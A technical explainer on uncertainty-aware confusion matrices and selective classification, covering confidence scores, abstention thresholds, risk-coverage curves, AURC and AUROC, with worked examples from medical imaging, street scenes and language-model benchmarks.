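# Uncertainty-aware confusion matrices for selective classification

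## Predictions, confidence and the option to abstain

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An uncertainty-aware confusion matrix is a two-by-two table that sorts a classifier's predictions by whether they were correct and whether the model marked them as certain. Its four counts show how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An ordinary confusion matrix instead compares predicted classes with true classes to show which ones, such as digits or diseases, the model mixes up. Mukhoti and Gal built an uncertainty-aware table in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) for networks that label the regions of street photographs. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues named it the "uncertainty confusion matrix" in *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection*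 (2020) and applied it to chest X-rays.

The uncertainty-aware confusion matrix is a tool of selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain. The idea is much older than deep learning. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) put its age at sixty years and applied it to deep networks. If a model can flag its doubtful cases, a person or a slower test can handle them, and the model's remaining answers should contain fewer mistakes.

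### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, gives every error the same weight. That is reasonable when somebody has to act on every prediction, but misleading when doubtful cases can be referred elsewhere, because an error flagged as doubtful then does much less damage than an unflagged one. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog et al., 2026) describes two equally accurate models in clinical triage. One has low confidence on most of its errors, so a clinician reviews them. The other queues a life-threatening case behind a routine one, with equal confidence in both.

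An invented example from Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, pushes this to the extreme. Model A predicts whether a stock will rise, fall or stay put. It is right 95% of the time and attaches a confidence of .95 to everything, mistakes included. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is .6 whenever it is right and .4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who trades only on B's .6 predictions never loses. With A there are far more trades to make, each carries a 5% risk, and nothing in the output shows which ones to avoid. (An investor who had to take a position on every stock would of course want A.)

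Real models differ in the same way, though less clearly. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested twenty language models on 524 items. For each answer, the model also chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gives a confidence score from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 80B Think were almost equally accurate, at 92.7% and 92.6%. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, was .717 for Sonnet and .518 for Qwen, where .5 is chance. Qwen withdrew only five of its 524 answers, so its confidence hardly varied. Each model made fewer than forty errors, so the later decimals are imprecise, but a gap of .2 is hard to attribute to chance.

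In the same experiment, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew about four fifths of its answers. Of those, 98.6% were correct, compared with 25.3% of the answers it kept. Accepting only the most confident tenth of its answers would have reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 11.3%. If its confidence score had been reversed, it would have separated correct from incorrect answers better than the score of any other model in the set.

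When a model may decline to answer, ranking by accuracy can favour the model with the worse record. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right, 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini first by two points, although it made nearly three times as many errors. In late 2026, accuracy and error rankings still have different leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right (4%).

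### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. An uncertainty score should be lower in that case, so negating one kind of score gives the other. Galil and colleagues point out that any real number can be used to rank predictions, and that the score needs to be between 0 and 1 only if it will be read as the probability of being correct.

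The simplest confidence score requires no extra computation because it is already in the model's output. The last layer of most neural classifiers is a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into one positive number per class, with all the numbers summing to one. The model predicts the class with the highest number, and that number serves as the confidence score. It is called the maximum softmax probability or the softmax response.

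The confidence score is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a network for reading handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on images of random noise. Yet a correctly classified digit still received a higher score than a misclassified one 97% of the time. The figure was 87% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, where the network erred much more often. An inflated score can therefore still rank predictions usefully, and deciding when to abstain depends mostly on that ranking.

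Entropy uses all the class probabilities instead of only the highest:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. It is an uncertainty score: zero when one class has all the probability, and largest when the classes share it equally. With two classes, entropy and the highest probability always rank predictions identically. With three or more they can part ways, and so can other scores. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) offers a small case of such a reversal, two images with class probabilities (.60, .39, .01) and (.55, .23, .22). The highest probability favours the first image, .60 against .55. The margin between the top two classes favours the second, .32 against .21. Entropy, with natural logarithms, comes to .72 for the first image and 1.00 for the second, so here it agrees with the highest probability. The predicted class is the same throughout.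 Only the order in which a system would accept the two predictions changes.

Both of these scores come from a single output of one network, and that output can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed estimating uncertainty with dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, pass the same input through the network many times, average the outputs and treat their spread as uncertainty. An ensemble uses the spread across separately trained networks instead. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) argued for ensembles as a simpler alternative to the Bayesian methods. The X-ray study by Asgharnezhad and colleagues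 used both dropout and ensembles, with 200 dropout passes in one version and 30 networks in another.

Averaging, though, hides disagreement between runs. Suppose two runs on a two-class problem return (.9, .1) and (.1, .9). Their average is (.5, .5), the same as if both runs had returned (.5, .5), so the entropy of the average is .693 in both cases. Mukhoti and Gal therefore also compute the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual runs. This is .693 − .325 = .368 for the runs that disagree and .693 − .693 = 0 for the runs that agree. A high value indicates that the model lacks training data for such inputs, so collecting more could help. Entropy alone does not distinguish this from noise in the input itself, which more data cannot remove.

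More computation does not reliably produce a better confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that dropout and the highest class probability performed almost identically on two sets of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, when the network abstained on 40% of images, the error rate on the rest was 10% with the highest probability and more than 20% with dropout. Asgharnezhad and colleagues found that ensembles best separated correct predictions from errors on the chest X-rays, but their test set held about 130 images and accuracy was roughly 94%, so there were only about eight errors.

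Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks had lost calibration as they grew more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer model families were both accurate and well calibrated.

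Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking predictions well, and vice versa. In the stock-market example, Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every prediction a score of .95 and is right 95% of the time, but identical scores are useless for choosing among its predictions. Model B is badly calibrated, since its .6 predictions are always right and its .4 predictions always wrong, yet its scores rank every right prediction above every wrong one.

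### From score to flag

A selective classifier answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the system flags the prediction as uncertain and either withholds it or passes it to a person. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which deals with identifying molecules from mass spectra, a rejected prediction can still be kept as a weaker candidate for an expert to review.

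Ten predictions will serve as the example from here on, listed by falling confidence, with the threshold at .75.

| Confidence | .99 | .97 | .95 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .70 | .60 | .55 | .51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Decision | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer | flag | flag | flag | flag |

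Crossing outcome with decision gives the four cells.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | confident correct answer, TC = 5 | flagged correct answer, FU = 2 |
| **Wrong** | confident error, FC = 1 | flagged error, TU = 2 |

The abbreviations come from Asgharnezhad and colleagues, who use the terms true and false certainty (TC, FC) and true and false uncertainty (TU, FU). "True" means that the confidence was appropriate, so a true uncertainty is a wrong answer marked as uncertain. Mukhoti and Gal label the same cells accurate or inaccurate, certain or uncertain. Medical papers sometimes borrow the vocabulary of diagnostic tests. For example, in *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) count a flagged error as a true positive because they treat the flag as a test for mistakes.

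The cells for confident correct answers and flagged errors both record good outcomes. Asgharnezhad and colleagues call the confident error the worst outcome. Views differ more on the flagged correct answer. They list it as false uncertainty but also describe it as fortunate, because the prediction was right. Mukhoti and Gal ask only that confident predictions be accurate, and accept that an unconfident one may be right or wrong. People who review the flagged cases may see a flagged correct answer less favorably, because checking it takes time without fixing an error.

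Two ratios describe the trade. Coverage is the share of all cases on which the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. With $N$ for the number of cases,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{TC + FC}{N} = \frac{6}{10}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{FC}{TC + FC} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

If the model answered all ten cases, it would get three wrong, an error rate of 30%. By flagging four cases, it lowers the error rate on the remaining six to about 17%, but it also withholds two correct answers.

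Raising the threshold to .96 removes the error at .95 and reduces selective risk to zero, but the model then answers only two of the ten cases and flags five correct predictions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes this trade-off as general, with higher coverage tending to lower the accuracy of the answers, and vice versa. The model is also mildly overconfident in this example. Before the threshold is raised, the six answered cases have an average confidence of .91 but are right 83% of the time, though ten cases are too few to judge calibration.

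On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini had a coverage of 99% and a selective risk of 76%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini had a coverage of 48% and a selective risk of 54%. The newer model was wrong less often when it answered, but more than half of its answers were still wrong.

### Three ways of scoring, and what each needs from the user

The most direct way to score a selective classifier is to fix a threshold, fill in the table and summarise its four counts in a few ratios. The user has to supply the threshold, and the result holds only for that threshold. In the example, the same model makes one confident error at a threshold of .75 and none at .96.

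A risk-coverage curve avoids the choice of a single threshold by plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold. The area under the curve summarises the result in one number. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes recent criticism that favours such summaries over single operating points. The area doesn't require the user to choose a threshold in advance, but it averages over some thresholds that no one would ever set. A user who knows what error rate they can tolerate can instead read off the coverage it allows. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this with a target of 1% error for a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Their method chose a threshold using half of the held-out images, and on the other half the network answered 79% of cases with an error rate of 0.92%.

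The remaining way assigns a loss to each outcome. Under Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) sets out in its modern form, the model answers only when its confidence is high enough to keep the expected loss from answering below the loss from abstaining. This gives the user a justified threshold, but it requires a figure for the loss from abstaining relative to an error, and confidence scores that can be treated as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that users could often supply the relative loss, and gave the example of choosing one for an autopilot that disengages and hands control back to the driver.

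## One table at a fixed threshold

With a fixed threshold, every prediction falls into one of four cells, and a reader can see the whole result at a glance. The table also describes the model as people will use it. A hospital that sends doubtful X-rays to a radiologist has to use one threshold at a time. The four counts show how many images the radiologist will have to check and how many mistakes will go unchecked.

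Each test photograph has a correct label, but nobody can supply a correct level of uncertainty for it. Mukhoti and Gal therefore use the table to judge a model's uncertainty by whether its predictions are right. Earlier work on street scenes had plotted accuracy against uncertainty. Mukhoti and Gal thought such plots were a good check on a single model, but they wanted numbers that would let an engineer choose between two models.

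### Street scenes, patch by patch

Mukhoti and Gal require only confident predictions to be accurate, because a network that has seen few examples of a class may label that class correctly and still be unsure.

They tested three versions of DeepLab-v3+, a network that assigns a class such as car or pedestrian to each pixel of a photograph. The photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. The first version was deterministic, so it always returned the same output for the same image. The second used Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which kept dropout on after training, at a fixed rate of 0.5. The third used Concrete dropout, in which the network learns the dropout rates during training. They used entropy and mutual information as uncertainty scores, but only entropy for the deterministic network, because its output doesn't vary between runs.

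Uncertainty usually spreads over a region of neighbouring pixels, and a single verdict on a whole image would be of little use. Mukhoti and Gal settled on patches of 4×4 pixels. A patch counts as accurate if more than half of its 16 pixels have the right class, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds the average over the validation images. The four counts give three ratios:

$$p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain}) = \frac{TC}{TC + FC}, \qquad p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate}) = \frac{TU}{TU + FC}, \qquad \text{PAvPU} = \frac{TC + TU}{N}$$

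PAvPU stands for "patch accuracy vs patch uncertainty". In the ten-prediction example, where TC = 5, FU = 2, TU = 2 and FC = 1, the ratios are 5/6, 2/3 and 7/10. The probability of being accurate when certain is one minus the selective risk.

| Network and score | p(accurate given certain) | p(uncertain given inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, entropy | .953 | .707 | .656 |
| MC dropout, entropy | .987 | .896 | .786 |
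| Concrete dropout, entropy | .991 | .914 | .803 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | .963 | .672 | .827 |
| Concrete dropout, mutual information | .967 | .707 | .853 |

With entropy as the score, both dropout networks beat the deterministic one on all three ratios, and Concrete dropout does slightly better than MC dropout. The choice between entropy and mutual information is harder because, for both dropout networks, entropy gives better conditional probabilities but mutual information gives better PAvPU.

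The reason is visible in the cells, which can be recovered from the three published ratios and the fact that the four shares add up to one. The counts below, per 1,000 patches, are reconstructed this way and do not appear in the paper.

| Network and score | TC | FU | TU | FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, entropy | 586 | 315 | 70 | 29 |
| MC dropout, entropy | 705 | 205 | 81 | 9 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 766 | 144 | 60 | 29 |

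With MC dropout, switching from mutual information to entropy removes about 20 confident errors per 1,000 patches and adds about 61 flagged correct answers. PAvPU weights the two equally, so it falls by about 41 in 1,000, or .04. But Mukhoti and Gal's own requirements don't treat a flagged correct answer as a fault, so entropy did better here by those requirements even though its PAvPU was lower.

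Some of the difference also comes from the threshold. With the threshold set at the average uncertainty, the network flagged about 29% of patches using entropy but only 20% using mutual information, and a score that flags more patches will usually catch more errors. The deterministic network's worse result is harder to attribute to the threshold, because that network flagged about 38% of patches, more than MC dropout with entropy, and still missed three times as many confident errors.

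(The reconstruction is approximate. For MC dropout, both scores imply that about 9% of patches were inaccurate, as they should, since the predictions are the same. For Concrete dropout the implied figures are 7.8% and 9.2%, which cannot both be right for one set of patches. Averaging ratios over images instead of pooling the counts could produce a mismatch like that.)

### What calibration error missed

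Mukhoti and Gal also used the experiment to argue that calibration error is a poor guide for choosing a model. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is a group of predictions with similar confidence, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Temperature scaling, a common correction, reduces this error by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax.

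After temperature scaling, the expected calibration errors were .018 for the deterministic network, .016 for MC dropout and .017 for Concrete dropout. The largest gap in any one group was similar for all three, between .18 and .20. There was little reason to prefer any of the networks based on these figures alone. In the four cells, however, the networks differed: the deterministic network left 29% of its inaccurate patches unflagged, and MC dropout left only 10%.

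The perfectly calibrated Model A in the stock-market example is an extreme version of the same problem. The deterministic network needed the strongest correction, with a constant of 4.7 against 3.1 and 3.2 for the others, which suggests that the three were not equally calibrated before correction. The result is therefore evidence against using calibration error after correction, and for using some measure of how well the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones, of which a table at one threshold is only one example.

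### The uncertainty confusion matrix

Two years later, Asgharnezhad and colleagues set the table out like the confusion matrix of a diagnostic test, with the flag in the role of the test and the wrong prediction in the role of the disease. Part of the appeal is familiarity. In the journal version of 2022, Asgharnezhad and colleagues argue that the resemblance to the traditional matrix makes the ratios easy to understand and apply. They define four, shown here with their values in the ten-prediction example:

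$$\text{USen} = \frac{TU}{TU + FC} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{USpe} = \frac{TC}{TC + FU} = \frac{5}{7}$$

$$\text{UPre} = \frac{TU}{TU + FU} = \frac{2}{4}, \qquad \text{UAcc} = \frac{TC + TU}{N} = \frac{7}{10}$$

Uncertainty sensitivity (USen) is the share of errors that the model flagged. Uncertainty specificity (USpe) is the share of correct answers that it left unflagged. Uncertainty precision (UPre) is the share of flagged predictions that were wrong. Uncertainty accuracy (UAcc) is the share of all predictions that were either wrong and flagged or correct and unflagged. It uses the same formula as PAvPU, but counts single predictions instead of patches.

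None of the four ratios is the error rate among confident answers, which is odd, since a user who acts on those answers would most want that number. It is easy to calculate from the counts (1/6 in the example) but not from any one of the ratios.

UAcc is a weighted average of specificity and sensitivity. If $a$ is the model's ordinary accuracy, then

$$\text{UAcc} = a \cdot \text{USpe} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{USen}$$

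In the example this is .7 × 5/7 + .3 × 2/3 = .7. When a model is right 95% of the time, specificity gets 95% of the weight, so whether the model flagged its errors barely affects UAcc.

### Chest X-rays

The experiment behind these definitions used 522 chest X-rays, 391 from patients with COVID-19 and 131 from people without it. Asgharnezhad and colleagues kept a quarter of them for testing. They trained a large network on thousands of other chest X-rays, then used it to extract features from the COVID-19 dataset and trained smaller networks on those features. To estimate uncertainty, they compared MC dropout, a plain ensemble, and an ensemble whose members also used dropout.

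A prediction counted as uncertain if its entropy exceeded 0.3, which they judged a good compromise among the four ratios. This is a fairly strict standard. If they measured entropy with base-2 logarithms, as the range of thresholds they tried suggests, a prediction needed a probability of about .95 to count as certain.

The ratios below are published, but the counts are again a reconstruction. They are whole numbers that add up to 131, a quarter of the images, and reproduce the ratios.

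| Method | USen | USpe | UPre | UAcc | TC | FU | TU | FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | .833 | .704 | .119 | 71.2% | 88 | 37 | 5 | 1 |
| Ensemble with dropout | .777 | .762 | .194 | 76.3% | 93 | 29 | 7 | 2 |
| Ensemble | .833 | .776 | .151 | 77.8% | 97 | 28 | 5 | 1 |

The fit is close throughout. The largest discrepancy is in the UAcc of MC dropout, where the counts give 71.0% instead of 71.2%. Asgharnezhad and colleagues state that they repeated each experiment 100 times, but the reported ratios probably describe one run, because averages over many runs would be unlikely to match a single set of whole numbers this well.

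The counts in the ensemble's row are easy for a hospital to use and more informative than any single ratio. The ensemble classifies 98 of the 131 images with confidence and gets one of them wrong. The other 33 go to a radiologist, and the ensemble's predictions for these are wrong in five cases and correct in 28. If the radiologist is always right, the number of errors drops from six to one, and the radiologist has to check a quarter of the images.

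Asgharnezhad and colleagues attribute the low precision of every method to the large number of correct predictions, and the counts support this explanation. The ensemble made only six errors, so even if it had flagged all six along with the same 28 correct images, its precision would have been 6/34, or 18%. We should expect a low UPre from an accurate model, and it does not necessarily mean that the flags are bad.

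The table is much weaker as a way of ranking the three methods. The plain ensemble and MC dropout each caught five errors out of six, and differ only in that the ensemble flagged nine fewer correct images. With so few errors, sensitivity is very imprecise. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) handles this problem in ordinary confusion matrices by replacing the counts with probability distributions, which gives each ratio a range. If every sensitivity is assumed equally likely beforehand, this approach gives a 95% range of 42% to 96% for a method that caught five errors out of six.

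UAcc favours the ensemble too, though the same ensemble would have scored 95% if it had flagged nothing.

All three methods were overconfident. The lowest expected calibration error was 9.85%, for the ensemble with dropout. The uncertainty flags were still useful, because most misclassifications fell on the uncertain side of the threshold. In the street scenes, calibration errors were nearly equal but the tables differed.

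### Different names for the same cells

Asgharnezhad and colleagues presented the matrix and its ratios as new, although they named Mukhoti and Gal's work as a motivation. Two papers from 2019 were even closer to the matrix than Mukhoti and Gal's. *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) estimated uncertainty by switching off individual connections in a network instead of whole units. It evaluated the estimates with the diagnostic-test layout, treating correctness as the truth and the flag as a prediction of it. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen, 2019) applied the same four cells to photographs of skin lesions. Both papers already used the term "uncertainty accuracy". The specificity and precision ratios do not appear in either paper or in Mukhoti and Gal.

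| Cell or ratio | Mukhoti and Gal | Mobiny and colleagues, DropConnect | Mobiny and colleagues, skin lesions | Asgharnezhad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC | accurate, certain | true negative | correct-certain | true certainty |
| FU | accurate, uncertain | false positive | correct-uncertain | false uncertainty |
| TU | inaccurate, uncertain | true positive | incorrect-uncertain | true uncertainty |
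| FC | inaccurate, certain | false negative | incorrect-certain | false certainty |
| TC/(TC + FC) | p(accurate given certain) | negative predictive value | p(correct given certain) | none |
| TU/(TU + FC) | p(uncertain given inaccurate) | true positive rate | p(uncertain given incorrect) | uncertainty sensitivity or recall |
| TC/(TC + FU) | none | none | none | uncertainty specificity |
| TU/(TU + FU) | none | none | none | uncertainty precision |
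| (TC + TU)/N | PAvPU | uncertainty accuracy | uncertainty accuracy | uncertainty accuracy |

Other papers call the ratio in the last row AvU, for accuracy versus uncertainty, or classification quality.

The borrowed diagnostic terms are the most likely to confuse readers. In a study of chest X-rays, a reader would normally take "false positive" to mean a healthy person the model declared ill. In the DropConnect paper's scheme, it means a correct prediction that was flagged, which could be a healthy person the model declared healthy.

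*The Certainty Ratio Cρ* (Aguilar-Ruiz, 2024) defines a different table with a similar name, the "probabilistic confusion matrix". Like the ordinary confusion matrix, it has true classes in rows and predicted classes in columns. For each example, the ordinary matrix adds 1 to the column of the predicted class, while the probabilistic matrix adds the model's probability for each class to that class's column. Suppose three images belong to class A, and a two-class model gives A probabilities of .9, .6 and .3. In the row for A, the ordinary matrix has 2 under A and 1 under B, while the probabilistic matrix has 1.8 and 1.2.

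No threshold is necessary, and a hesitant correct answer counts for less than a firm one. Aguilar–Ruiz derives a ratio from this matrix, intended to show how much of a classifier's measured performance comes from confident predictions. But the sums mix firm and hesitant predictions. A total of 1.2 under B could come from one confident error and some leftover doubt, or from three images at .4 each, all classified correctly. The matrix therefore cannot show how many confident errors there were or how many cases a person would have to review.

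### Uses beyond street scenes and chest X-rays

Researchers soon applied the uncertainty confusion matrix to problems outside medicine. In *Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Deep Learning*, Habibpour, Gharoun and colleagues (2021) compared the same three methods on 12,398 test transactions, with an entropy threshold of 0.4. The ensemble had a UAcc of .85, a specificity of .86 and a sensitivity of .67, so a third of its errors counted as certain. If the ensemble was about as accurate as the single network, which was right 90% of the time, it made roughly 400 confident errors.

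This test set is nearly a hundred times as large as the one in the X-ray study, so chance affects the ratios much less. The methods also scored closer together, with UAcc from .82 to .85 and sensitivity from .63 to .69. The ensemble had the highest UAcc, while the ensemble with dropout flagged the largest share of errors. Half of the transactions in the dataset were fraudulent, but genuine payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones in practice, so a bank could not expect the same share of cases in each cell.

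Habibpour, Gharoun and colleagues (2021) reported only UAcc in *An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Defect Detection in Casting Products*. They used 1,300 photographs of cast-iron pump impellers, 781 of them defective, and held out a quarter for testing. They built four ensembles, each using features from a different pretrained network. UAcc ranged from 97% to 99%, which means that between three and ten of the about 325 test images fell in the undesired cells. UAcc would be the same whether those cases were all sound parts that an engineer checks needlessly or all confident mistakes, some of which might send a cracked impeller to a customer.

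A method can have a higher UAcc and still detect errors less well. Mobiny and colleagues compared DropConnect with MC dropout on labeling organs in abdominal CT scans. They plotted each ratio against the threshold and measured the area under the curve. DropConnect had the larger area for UAcc (92.6% against 91.5%) but the smaller area for the share of errors flagged (6.7% against 10.8%).

The skin-lesion study comes closest to testing the table in its intended setting, with a doctor taking over the flagged cases. Mobiny and colleagues trained networks on a public collection of 10,015 images covering seven types of lesion. Their best network was right 83.6% of the time overall. They rescaled entropy from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.3, the network was right about 95% of the time when certain and flagged over 80% of its errors.

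They then simulated a dermatologist diagnosing the flagged cases. With a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time, referring about 35% of the images raised the pair's accuracy to almost 90%, higher than either alone. With a beginner who is right 60% of the time, the network did better without help. The simulation probably somewhat overstates the doctors' accuracy, because it applies a fixed accuracy to the referred images, and images that are hard for a network may well be harder than average for a person too.

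One of their results shows the risk of relying on a single table for all classes. Referring the uncertain cases made the remaining predictions more accurate for five of the seven lesion types, but not for melanoma, the dangerous skin cancer that such a system most needs to catch. The network's uncertainty was not significantly higher on the melanomas it got wrong than on those it got right. The pooled ratios still looked good because melanomas were a minority of the images. A separate table for each class would have exposed the problem, if the test set contained enough melanomas to fill the cells of their table.

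## Scoring over every threshold

A table at a fixed threshold describes one way of using a model, and users have different needs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes a user who sets a maximum selective risk and wants the highest coverage within that limit. In the ten-prediction example, a user who tolerates a selective risk of up to 20% can let the model answer seven cases, while one who tolerates no errors can let it answer only two. A clinic with time to review only one case in ten has to let the model answer nine, two of them incorrectly.

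A single table can also make a weak confidence score look good. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared a single network with an ensemble that averages its output with a second network's. On 917 images of cervical cells, the single network made 31 errors and the ensemble 25, a difference that chance could explain. If each had answered only its most confident 18% of cases, neither would have made a mistake. Tables at 18% coverage and at full coverage would therefore have shown two similar models. In between they differ greatly: the single network's first error came just after 18.3% coverage, and the ensemble's only after 72.8%. (Each of these two figures depends on where one image falls in the ranking, so they are less solid than they look.)

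In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) accept evaluation at a fixed threshold for a particular application, such as telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. To compare methods in general, they want a score that covers all thresholds.

### From a table to a curve

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" for what others had called classification with a reject option. They named the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off and analysed it for noise-free data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to deep networks, where they could no longer assume this, and described the risk-coverage curve as the "entire performance profile" of a selective classifier.

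That description is accurate as far as the four cells go. Each table is one point on the curve, and the point gives back the table once the model's accuracy is known. With accuracy $a$, coverage $c$, selective risk $r$ and $N$ cases,

$$FC = rcN, \quad TC = (1-r)cN, \quad TU = (1-a)N - FC, \quad FU = aN - TC.$$

At the threshold of .75, the example has $a = .7$, $c = .6$ and $r = 1/6$, and these values give back the original four counts. The curve also gives the accuracy, because the selective risk at full coverage is the error rate.

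To draw the curve, start with the most confident prediction and let the model answer one more case at a time.

| Cases answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | .333 | .250 | .200 | .167 | .143 | .250 | .222 | .300 |

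The risk jumps to a third at the model's third answer, which is wrong. It falls over the next four answers, which are correct, and jumps again at the eighth. So more coverage doesn't always mean more risk, and a user of this model would do better to accept seven answers than three.

### The area under the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, introduced the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, as a summary. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, who use it to train language models, compute it as the average of the selective risks:

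$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the selective risk when the model answers its $k$ most confident cases. The ten risks in the example add up to 1.865, so the AURC is .187. If someone picked one of the ten coverages at random, this is the error rate they should expect among the answers. A score that ranked the predictions at random would average .3, the model's overall error rate.

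No score could reduce the AURC to zero, because the three errors are included once every answer is accepted. The best ranking puts them last, so the selective risk is zero for the first seven answers, then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which gives an area of .065. The excess AURC is the actual area minus this best possible area, which is .122 here.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv used excess AURC to test a method that computes confidence from snapshots of a network saved during training. On CIFAR-100, the method reduced the excess AURC of the softmax response from .051 to .040. On CIFAR-10, it reduced it by only 6%. Several later studies found that accuracy still affects excess AURC, although subtracting the best possible area is meant to leave a measure of ranking alone.

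A policy with a good area can also be weak at the coverage a user needs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that does best when the model answers 50–70% of cases but falls behind at 80%. Despite its good area, it would be the wrong choice for a hospital that needs 80% coverage. This pattern occurred in one of the paper's experiments with dropout.

### The ROC curve for errors

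The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, borrowed from diagnostic testing, measures only the ranking. It is drawn by going down the same list of ten predictions, moving up for each correct answer and to the right for each error. The height is the share of all correct answers accepted so far, which is the uncertainty specificity. The horizontal position is the share of all errors accepted so far, which is one minus the uncertainty sensitivity. A four-cell table is also a point on this curve, and the table at .75 is the point (1/3, 5/7).

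With seven right answers and three wrong ones, each upward step is 1/7 and each step to the right is 1/3. The steps to the right happen at heights of 2/7, 6/7 and 7/7, so the area under the curve, or AUROC, is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{7} + \frac{6}{7} + \frac{7}{7}\right) = \frac{15}{21} = .714.$$

Counting pairs gives the same number. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of the 21 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

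AUROC does not depend on how many errors a model makes. Model B in the stock-market example has a perfect AUROC of 1 although it is wrong 60% of the time.

### Comparing methods under one protocol

By 2022, four largely separate groups of researchers were working on methods to detect a classifier's mistakes, each with its own tests and scores. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the groups shared a goal and that their methods should be compared on the same terms. They also showed why comparing methods by AUROC alone is unfair. A method such as dropout changes the network and therefore its errors, so different methods are scored on different sets of errors. A method that made the network worse could raise its AUROC if the mistakes it added were all easy to detect.

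ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, shows this difficulty in practice. On both CIFAR datasets, it separated right from wrong answers better than the softmax response averaged over dropout runs, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate. AURC reflects both effects, and dropout had the better (lower) score, with .0670 against .0727 on CIFAR-100 and .00523 against .00532 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 difference is too small to mean much.

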